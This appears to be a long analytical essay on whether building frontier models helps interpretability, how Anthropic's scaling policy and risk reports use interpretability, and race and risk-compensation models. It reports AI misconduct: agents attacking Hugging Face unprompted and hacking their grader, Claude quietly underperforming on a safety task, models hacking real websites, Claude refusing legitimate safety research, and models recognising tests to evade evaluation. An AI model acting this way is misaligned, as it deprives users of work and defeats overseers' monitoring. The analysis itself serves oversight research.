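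The company's official case is broader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, claims that being at the frontier lets the company favour especially beneficial uses of AI and gives it credibility when it warns governments about risks. The company also argues that it can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, whereas from outside the frontier it could only theorise about how to make them work. A university could discover a way to detect deception, but a company that sells a leading model is better placed to show that the method is affordable in daily use. This is a reasonable argument for having a place in the market, but it doesn't show that researchers need a better model to study.

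Anthropic also said that it did not want to preserve its position regardless of the consequences. It judged the risks from its models to be low, and said that its argument might have to rest more on the benefits if the risks rose. In September, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of one of those risks, catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

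Being at the frontier also has a drawback, because it speeds up other developers. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged in August that other developers train on its models' outputs, use Claude in their own research and pick up the company's ideas, and that its commercial success draws investment into the field. Anthropic still concluded that the benefits of its work outweigh the harms. thezvi can see both sides but notes that the company cannot be objective about this. In November, Amodei argued that a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' safety standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

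### The comparison with bacteria

In September 2026, Amodei used the need for capable models to argue for slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception or cheating. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

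This is a good argument for having today's models, but it does not by itself support building the next ones. If today's models contain an almost endless amount to discover, researchers can study them for a long time before they need new ones. They also started with a backlog. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that AI as a whole was "further ahead" than interpretability.

Fast scaling makes the backlog worse. Suppose a thorough study of a model takes six months and the developer trains a better model every two months. When the study ends, the model it examined is three generations behind. If the developer instead trains a new model every six months, the studied model is only one generation behind. A slower developer therefore gets more understanding out of each model, which is how Amodei wants to use the time.

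The comparison is also easy to reuse. In 2028, a developer could compare 2026 models to bacteria and say that real insight requires 2030 models. This argument would justify scaling indefinitely unless the developer named a question that researchers cannot answer by studying existing models and explained why studying the next model would answer it.

A better argument for building the next model is that it could do safety research itself. Bowman thinks that if people have adequate safeguards for broadly superhuman AI, it will probably be because AI systems greatly accelerated safety research first. This argument is about the work the model would do, though, and it depends on the untested assumption that AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research.

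Bacteria have no psychology, but biologists learned from them much of what they know about how genes switch on and off, and some of the principles hold in human cells. Interpretability is often more like genetics than psychology, because it looks for mechanisms that large and small models may share.

### What carries over from small models

Most early work on circuits used small models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tested the same techniques on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers studied how the model matches the text of the correct answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. The techniques worked. One was activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see which ones change the answer. The team identified a small set of components that produced the letter, but had mixed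 results in working out what the features in some of them meant.

Some tools can even move from one model to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, began with a direction in one model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. They fitted a map between that model and a second one, using prompts that nobody had labelled. If *a* is the first model's activation on a prompt and *b* is the second model's, the map is a matrix *M* for which

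*b* ≈ *M* *a*.

A direction *d* in the first model then corresponds to *M* *d* in the second. The researchers checked this by adding the translated direction to the second model's activations and by removing it. They also transferred a direction that tracks whether an answer is correct and a probe for sentiment. They tested 110 pairs of models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

How much transferred depended on the prompts used to fit the map. A score for the map's coverage, which also needs no labels, tracked the results across more than 16,000 runs. This is encouraging for researchers with small budgets, who could find a direction in a small model and carry it to a large one. But coverage is a serious limit for safety, because the map may not carry over a tool for detecting deception if none of the prompts makes a model deceive anyone. The method also needs activations from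 the second model, so somebody must already have trained that model and given the researchers access to its internals.

Other tools have done less well on larger models. *LatentLens* (2026) describes a method for reading how a model represents parts of an image. The method scored 86 per cent for interpretability on a 7-billion-parameter version of Molmo and 78 per cent on a 72-billion-parameter version. It scored 55 to 62 per cent on two other 7-billion-parameter models, but only 33 to 35 per cent on two with 32 and 34 billion. Size may not explain the whole difference, because these models also differ in design, and Molmo closely resembles the models in the researchers' main experiments. The method still beat the older ones on all six models.

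The most helpful advance would be predicting a large model's interpretability before anyone trains it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts this for models with a built-in module that represents concepts in a form people can understand. The researchers measured small models across a thousandfold range of computing power and extrapolated to a model with 8 billion parameters. They forecast its text-prediction error to within 0.11 nats, the usual unit for this error. Interpretability scores improved with more computing power, but the researchers' predictions of those scores for the larger model were much less precise. A model with 8 billion parameters is also still small, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models, especially those without such a module.

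The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that models above about 70 billion parameters have too many combinations of components to analyse by hand, and that each word of output may depend on more components. Superposition may also be more severe, which would make individual features harder to isolate. Another survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), concludes that it "remains uncertain" whether techniques from smaller models will transfer to frontier systems.

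These results suggest that researchers can invent many methods on small models, and reject some of them there, but have to check the rest on large ones. Google DeepMind needed only a 9-billion-parameter model to find that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler probes, but the J-lens experiment on blackmail required a model capable of recognising a test and changing its behaviour. Researchers could do much of this checking on models that already exist.

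### Behaviour that appeared first in frontier models

The strongest evidence for the frontier argument is that recent models have done things their predecessors could not. In Amodei's main example, from 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Researchers could hardly have observed this behavior in 2023 models.

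Anthropic's August risk report describes a subtler case. According to thezvi, the company asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, without openly refusing. Staff discovered this three days later, when they read its notebook. thezvi doubts that it was an alignment failure, since the request was itself dangerous, but agrees that silent underperformance on safety research could become a serious problem.

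Researchers don't have to study a behaviour in frontier models just because it was first seen in one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted cheating and flattery in an openly available model. Anthropic's February report also recommends building models with deliberate flaws, to study risks that might otherwise surface only much later. Researchers still need some natural cases for comparison, but current models have already provided several, including the bug that Claude Opus 4.6 planted.

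A developer that expects its next model to behave in surprising ways has a reason to study that model, but also a reason not to build it yet. It could first test how well it predicts surprises by having one team study an older model and forecast its successor's behaviour, while another team keeps the successor's results hidden. If the forecasts were poor, the developer would have little basis for expecting to understand a model that did not exist yet.

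Anthropic already relies on this kind of prediction. In February, it argued that experience with Claude Opus 4.5 offered some reassurance about Opus 4.6, because the two were similar and the improvement was moderate. The argument gets weaker as the capability gap between models grows. Anthropic says the next major jump in capability, from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, was much bigger than the one that followed it.

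Building a new model can also make it harder to understand. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. They are supposed to keep that reasoning out of training, as they are with interpretability scans. thezvi reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation in 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and in 2.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this substantially reduced its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

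### Access without training

Researchers can study a capable model without having built it. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone with enough computing power can record its activations, alter them and train new versions. Armstrong et al. and Sheshadri et al. worked this way. But Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders need permission to study Claude in any way that goes beyond ordinary use.

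Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes giving selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it went on sale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release and found that it sometimes refused to help with safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic admits that it had not noticed this, though it considers the refusals rare and easy to get round. thezvi adds that the institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's process.

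Access can include documents as well as models. METR did not need to train a frontier model for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report, as well as a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

These examples mostly concern behaviour and documents, whereas interpretability needs a model's activations. A developer could give outsiders access to them without handing over the weights, by running the outsiders' tools on its own computers and returning the results. The embedded evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic might be able to do something similar.

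Somebody still has to train the model, and a less careful developer might refuse access to researchers who could find embarrassing flaws. This is the best reason for wanting a careful company at the frontier. It would justify keeping roughly level with rivals but not moving ahead of them, and only if the company gives researchers access.

Anthropic's recent practice on this is mixed. In 2022, it kept the first Claude for safety research before releasing it. In August 2026, it disclosed a more capable model, known only as Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using it "heavily" for coding, data generation and work as an agent. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it for purposes other than safety research, including building the next model.

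## Whether interpretability results decide training and release

A developer can study a model without letting the results decide what happens to it. If understanding makes scaling acceptable, a lack of understanding must be able to stop it, and a developer's rules should provide for that. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He could have meant that a bad or missing scan would block a release, or only that the company would weigh scans along with its other evidence. Anthropic's rules and its conduct in 2026 fit the second reading better.

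### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on the risks of increasingly capable models and the safeguards they need. The first version, from September 2023, defined a series of capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

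The pledge went further than Amodei's 2025 warning about deployment because it covered training as well as release, but it did not make understanding the model a condition of either. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with misuse of models. A company can reduce that risk with filters and protection against theft, without knowing how its model works.

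Interpretability mattered more for a requirement that applied later. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. This put the burden of proof on the company, which couldn't make such a case without knowing whether its model was deceptive. The requirement did not name a method, and convincing behavioural tests might have satisfied it, but Anthropic could still have had to hold back a model it understood poorly.

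Anthropic came close to having to write one. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests for this threshold that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model had reached it. In one test, the model made a piece of low-level code run 427 times as fast, and a 300-fold speedup was meant to represent 40 hours of an expert's work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

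On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that such judgements were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, so Opus 4.6 never had to meet the old requirement.

### What version 3.0 asks for

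Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) distinguishes the company's own plans, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Under commitments in an appendix, the company aims to stay in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

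Anthropic recommends that a developer whose systems can automate AI research make a strong argument that its models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It expects this argument to combine restrictions inside the company, monitoring of the models' behaviour and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. It also wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since those systems might by then be doing much of the research behind it. Interpretability could supply some of this evidence, but a developer could follow the recommendation without it.

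Anthropic's plans for itself include, at the same threshold, alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", the branch of the field that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms. The plan does not define what result would be good enough, or make training or release depend on the result. The more detailed version was one of the company's roadmap goals, which are "not hard commitments" under its policy. Anthropic has since retired that goal.

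Anthropic revised the policy four times by July. In April, it added that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require a pause. A later revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time. Both powers are useful, but outsiders still can't tell from them when Anthropic would have to stop.

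### The case for dropping the pledge, and the case against

Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weaker ones, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

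The danger of falling behind rivals is a serious argument against pausing alone. It resembles the weak version of the case for scaling but is much harder to combine with the conditional version, because a company that will stop only if its rivals do cannot claim that its own lack of understanding is enough reason to stop. The argument also depends on the size of the company's lead. A developer six months ahead could pause for three months and still be at the frontier, so the danger of falling behind does not justify giving up every unilateral commitment.

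Anthropic's second reason was that it could not say far in advance which tests would show a model was dangerous or which safeguards would be enough. It therefore replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for strong arguments, and acknowledged that one developer's idea of a good argument might differ greatly from another's. It thought outside bodies should ideally judge these arguments. This uncertainty applies to interpretability too, because nobody yet knows what a scan would have to show. It also makes it easier for a developer to accept its own argument when a release is due.

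Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the policy's closest readers, wrote in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. He thought the new policy would somewhat influence what Anthropic did, but that its basic design principle was flexibility.

By August he had stopped taking such documents literally. He expected a leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stayed just under the threshold. To him, Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to have made good decisions about what to release. He wanted to return to the original idea of an if-then commitment, in which a company decides beforehand what it will do if something happens. He accepted that rules could sometimes become more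 lenient, but he wanted a much higher bar for changing them, especially when the company was facing the event they covered.

His worry applies especially to interpretability. A company will usually get an unclear scan when the model is finished, customers are waiting and the team has many reassuring results from other tests. A rule made earlier would protect the company from its own reasoning at that moment. Flexibility helps if the company's judgement is good, but outsiders have to trust that judgement with no promise to check it against.

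### How much of the safety conclusion rests on interpretability

Anthropic's February risk report shows what interpretability contributed to a decision. The company concluded that catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely. Much of its argument concerned hidden goals that the model might pursue across many situations. Anthropic made three claims about such goals and considered none of the claims sufficient alone.

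| Claim | Main evidence | What interpretability added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training methods rarely produce such goals | Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of creating such goals deliberately | Some reassurance from limited studies of recent models |
| The assessment found no such goals | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, and outside tests | Several person-weeks of open-ended investigation |
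| The model could not have hidden them | Its ordinary mistakes and its weakness at covert tasks | The same investigation, and a way of making the model less likely to believe it was in a test |

The company wrote that it did not yet understand its models' internal states well enough to make "a definitive assessment on the basis of studying the model in isolation". It compared this limit to neuroscience's inability to rule out deception in a person, and said it had to look for several kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion.

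Some of that evidence came from the failures of Opus 4.6, which made mistakes with dates and sometimes deleted files by accident. Anthropic argued that such an unreliable model would probably have revealed a hidden goal. When researchers told the model to carry out a secret task alongside its main one while they monitored its reasoning, it succeeded only 18 per cent of the time. In another test, paraphrasing the model's written reasoning did not make it worse at mathematics, which suggested that the wording contained no hidden code.

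Anthropic thought the interpretability investigation was likely, though not certain, to have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch misalignment in situations the researchers had not studied. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance of a misaligned goal that is active almost everywhere, and a 20 per cent chance of dangerous behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. If the investigation would catch the goal 70 per cent of the time and the behaviour 10 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance of the goal to about 0.6 per cent, but the chance of the behaviour only to about 18 per cent.

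The unusual situations may also matter most. Mowshowitz points out that one of them is when a model is confident that nobody is testing it. A model that misbehaves only then has what Anthropic would call a context-dependent flaw, which is harder to find but no less dangerous.

Anthropic would probably have reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 without interpretability, but with less support on one important point. The company called the model's ability to recognise tests the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. Researchers altered the model's activations to suppress features that could lead it to believe it was in a test, and ran most of the important evaluations both with and without this change. Otherwise, they would have had to rely more on records of real use. Interpretability's contribution is easy to overlook because it made the behavioural tests more trustworthy instead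 of producing a separate assessment of the model.

The investigators used several methods, including sparse autoencoder features and circuit maps. Anthropic says in the system card that it "experimented with interpretability methods" as part of the assessment. A company can learn a lot from such experiments without making release depend on their results.

### An argument that depends on weak models

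Other parts of the February argument will become less convincing as models improve. A more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes and may be better at carrying out a secret task. The RSP says that the argument against sabotage may at first rely heavily on the limits of a model's abilities. Once those limits are gone, a developer will need better evidence about what the model is trying to do, and interpretability is one of the few ways to get it.

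Anthropic's August report covered more capable models, but its first argument still relied on their weaknesses. In Mowshowitz's account, the company argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities because they were poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. It conceded that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for the time being, but noted that nearly all the evidence came from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise.

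He was more doubtful about Anthropic's argument that it would notice serious misbehaviour by monitoring its models. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed its records after events at OpenAI. Actions like these in the outside world are generally easier to detect than an intention inside a model.

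In the same report, Anthropic defined a misaligned computation partly as one that a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood the situation, for example through "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The definition is sensible because it covers scheming that leaves no trace in a model's answers. But it also means that nobody can yet check directly whether a model contains the misaligned computations Anthropic is trying to rule out.

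### When the scan finishes after the release

Interpretability results can stop a release only if they are ready before it. In a roadmap goal it has since retired, Anthropic aimed to audit any model significantly more capable than those in the previous risk report before releasing it to the public, using both interpretability and other techniques. Anthropic saw a risk of interpretability work on new models "taking longer than initial release dates". If that happened, it would have to either delay the release or accept an incomplete audit, and it did not say which it would choose.

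The timetable was looser for models that Anthropic used only internally. It planned to audit some of them within a reasonable period after deployment, including any that were significantly more capable than earlier models and were used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before an audit is complete. The company would then have to finish the audit and seek another approval. This is a real check, but the model could have spent weeks writing code for its successor before the company completed those steps.

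A developer could keep to its schedule by scanning earlier versions of a model during training. That would give researchers more time and might reveal a problem before the developer had paid for the full training run. Researchers would still have to examine the finished model, since training can change it after the early scans, and keep the results of those scans from influencing the training.

Amodei's idea of using interpretability as a hidden test makes its role in release decisions especially important, because developers who keep the results out of training have to act on them in some other way, such as by delaying a model or restricting its use. Anthropic says the deceptive behaviour its automated audit found in four deliberately misaligned models would have been enough to trigger a major investigation in a real product. That finding came from behavioural tests, and an investigation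 is a weaker response than a halt, but a similar rule for evidence from a model's internals would at least oblige someone to respond.

### What held models back in 2026

Anthropic held models back in 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. He was answering Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepted that the company had given up a lot through the delay and the other decisions Amodei listed, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of those decisions.

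Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some newer models until it has better misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. The risk here is what people might do with a model, and a developer can discover that risk without studying the model's internal aims. The reason for keeping Model 2 in-house is less clear. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialised for general use or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may worry about helping competitors go faster.

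The delay closest to what the conditional version requires was a delay to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than was in place at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

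Anthropic gave different reasons for the delay to different audiences. In its 26 October filing with the US securities regulator, it said it had delayed the training by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model and its intellectual property, as Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports. Amodei's essay also cited the quality of the model's alignment. Both reasons can be true, and work on alignment may have become part of the plan after October. But protection against theft would matter just as much if researchers understood the model perfectly. An interpretability scan could in principle reveal a shortfall in alignment, but Amodei says the company had raised its standard and doesn't describe an alarming result.

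Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see when training starts. The writer believes that Anthropic did move the date, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but points out that the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 all went on sale that autumn, so Anthropic kept releasing new products despite the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, are making that move, and that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

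These disadvantages to Anthropic make the delay more credible as a safety measure. The delay also weakens the argument Anthropic gave in February, because the company delayed its own training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A company can evidently pause briefly and stay at the frontier. But the delay does not show that Anthropic would accept a longer one, and no published threshold required it.

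In the same essay, Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, on "how well we can look inside it", and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The delay is some evidence of willingness. According to Mathur, Anthropic is also assessing its major algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before it uses them in training. That comes closer to making understanding a condition of scaling, since a method that produced more capable but less transparent models could fail the assessment. Whether the assessment ever blocks a method will depend on the standard it sets and on whether the people applying it can overrule those who want to use the method.

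## Whether an expected fix makes developers less cautious

A developer that expects interpretability to catch most flaws has less reason to hold a model back, so it may become less careful. If it speeds up enough as a result, better detection can leave everyone in more danger.

### A small model of speed and detection

A simple model shows how this could happen. It is an illustration and uses no real data. A developer chooses a speed *s* and gains *b* × *s* from it. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *d*)*s*², where *k* measures how dangerous the technology is and *d* is the share of flaws the developer detects and fixes. The developer bears only a share *λ* of that harm, so it maximises

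*b* *s* − *λ* *k* (1 − *d*) *s*².

It speeds up until going slightly faster would cost it as much as it would gain, which happens at

*s* = *b* ÷ [2*λk*(1 − *d*)].

At that speed, the total harm to everyone is

*b*² ÷ [4*λ*²*k*(1 − *d*)].

Better detection makes this figure larger. When *d* rises from 0 to 0.5, the developer doubles its speed. Detection halves the harm at any given speed, but doubling the speed quadruples the harm, so total harm doubles.

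Harm rises much more when a developer overestimates its tools. Suppose it believes it detects 80 per cent of flaws but detects only 50 per cent. It then goes five times as fast as it would with no detection, and total harm is 0.5 × 5² = 12.5 times as high. With an accurate belief, harm would only have doubled. Most of the damage therefore comes from the overestimate, and no developer has yet measured how many naturally occurring flaws its tools miss.

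The share of harm the developer bears, *λ*, represents moral hazard. Halving it quadruples total harm, however good detection is. It also determines whether the benefits of going faster outweigh the harm. If the developer bears all the harm, its gain is twice the harm, and better detection doubles both. If it bears only a quarter, the harm is twice the gain, and better detection doubles the net loss. Risk compensation can therefore be a sensible use of a safer technology when whoever takes the risk also bears the harm.

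These results assume that each extra unit of speed is worth as much as the last. Other assumptions give different results when *d* rises from 0 to 0.5:

| What determines speed | Change in speed | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit of speed brings the same gain | Doubles | Doubles |
| Each doubling of speed brings the same gain | Up 41% | None |
| Competition or chip supply fixes the speed | None | Halves |

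In this model, a developer that halves its undetected flaws can speed up by 41 per cent before it does more harm than it did originally. A developer that doubles its speed must detect 75 per cent of flaws to do no more harm than it would have done at the old speed with no detection.

The essay *Notes on risk compensation* reaches similar conclusions with a different model. Outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, and a company then chooses the capability *C* of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). If there is no catastrophe, the company values the outcome at *C* + *v*, where *v* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It chooses *C* = *S* − *v*, as long as *S* is greater than *v*.

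If *v* is zero, the chance of survival is always about 37 per cent, because the company uses all the extra safety to deploy more capable systems. If *v* is 1, the company deploys nothing risky until *S* exceeds 1. The chance of survival then falls from 100 per cent to 61 per cent when *S* reaches 2, and to 47 per cent when *S* reaches 4. In this case, the first safety improvements reduce the chance of survival most because they make a dangerous product worth deploying. If *v* is zero and the company always thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, the chance of survival falls to about 14 per cent.

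Aviation shows how this effect can reverse. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying became common, further safety work greatly reduced the crashes per flight because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Whether AI resembles early or modern aviation depends on how much more a developer could gain if it stopped worrying about safety.

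### What race models assume

A developer with rivals has more to gain from speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

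If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − *µ* ÷ (*en*),

or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If two teams know each other's capabilities, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because teams that are nearly level have more reason to cut corners.

In this model, a team's safety depends only on how much caution it chooses, and every precaution slows the team down. The model leaves out research that makes systems safer without reducing speed. Two extensions of the two-team example show that the effect of such research depends on its kind.

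In one scenario, research halves how much each precaution slows a team down. The teams then take full precautions, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero. In the other scenario, a detector prevents a share of disasters, whatever precautions the winning team took. If that share is one-third, both teams abandon their precautions and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. If the share is half, the chance returns to its original 50 per cent, and if it is 80 per cent, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

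Interpretability could make developers more cautious or less. If companies are tempted to skip slow scans, faster ones make the precaution easier to take. But if companies expect a scan to catch whatever goes wrong elsewhere, they may take less care over training and security. A company's behaviour after it adopts the tool therefore matters as well as the tool's accuracy.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models how better safety technology affects a race between companies. Each company chooses a point on a curve that shows how well a system can perform at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. The company can keep the extra safety or exchange it for performance that helps it beat its rivals. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app, competition can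 completely eliminate the safety benefit.

However, companies may already be performing as well as they practically can. They then can't trade extra safety for more performance, so any safety breakthrough reduces risk. Safety research is therefore most certain to help when companies care little about safety and are already going as fast as they can. Companies that have been holding back could respond to a breakthrough by speeding up, so only a large one is certain to make them safer overall.

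Modeling Cooperation thinks a breakthrough is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice. In its model, total risk rises only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. The detector in the second extension also works at every level of performance, so its peak of 67 per cent is what could happen under assumptions that favour the critics, not a forecast.

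Risk can also rise when actors choose among a few distinct options. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If they deploy it, they can choose a powerful version or a weaker, safer one.

Suppose a state will accept a disaster risk of up to 15 per cent for the powerful version, and the safer version carries a 5 per cent risk. If the powerful version's risk is 20 per cent, the state uses the safer one. If research then cuts the powerful version's risk to 12 per cent, the state switches to it, and the risk the state faces rises from 5 to 12 per cent. The research makes the state safer than it was at the start only once it brings the powerful version's risk below 5 per cent. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the powerful version already, so safety research starts to reduce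 their risk sooner.

Faster safety progress can also make developers more willing to wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Faster safety progress shortens the time a firm has to pause, which makes it easier for the firms to sustain mutual restraint. But even when safety advances nearly as fast as the firms can, both may still race because each expects the other to.

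That model treats *d* as fixed and so takes safety progress as given. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that speed reduces safety progress by leaving researchers less time at each level of capability. A company that speeds up because it expects a good scan may therefore have a worse one when it needs it, so the model probably understates the danger of relying on a promised scan.

### When competition fixes the pace

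The case for interpretability is strongest if safety research doesn't affect the speed of capability development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that takes extra computing power for safety research from its customers rather than from capability research, so each new capability arrives on the same date as before. In a scenario that starts with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the extra safety research reduces the chance to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real risk.

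In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines why three companies would race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the companies take 18 months when racing and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they devote to capability research.

Gan's model separates the effect of the prize for arriving first from the effect of each company bearing only part of the harm. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and bearing only part of the harm would together make a company reject a month's delay only if it reduced hazard by less than 0.0075, so the prize must account for the rest of the company's unwillingness to delay. This suggests that the prize could keep companies moving fast even if they expected no help from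 interpretability.

This is only weak evidence about real companies, because Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. The model shows how strong competition would need to be to produce that behaviour, but doesn't measure how strong it is. Competition also doesn't necessarily hold a company's speed constant. A company already moving as fast as it can cannot respond to better detection by speeding up, but one that is still holding back might, and competition gives it more reason to do so.

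People may respond more to their position in a race than to the level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. If company leaders behave the same way, news that a rival has pulled ahead may reduce their caution more than news of a better interpretability scan.

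Rules can also determine whether safety progress speeds up development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares fixed development dates with a limit on the risk a company may run each month. If safety research goes better than expected, risk falls under fixed dates, whereas under a risk limit the company can develop faster at the same risk as before. A regulator might accept that trade, but risk compensation would then be part of the policy.

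### Evidence from promised climate fixes

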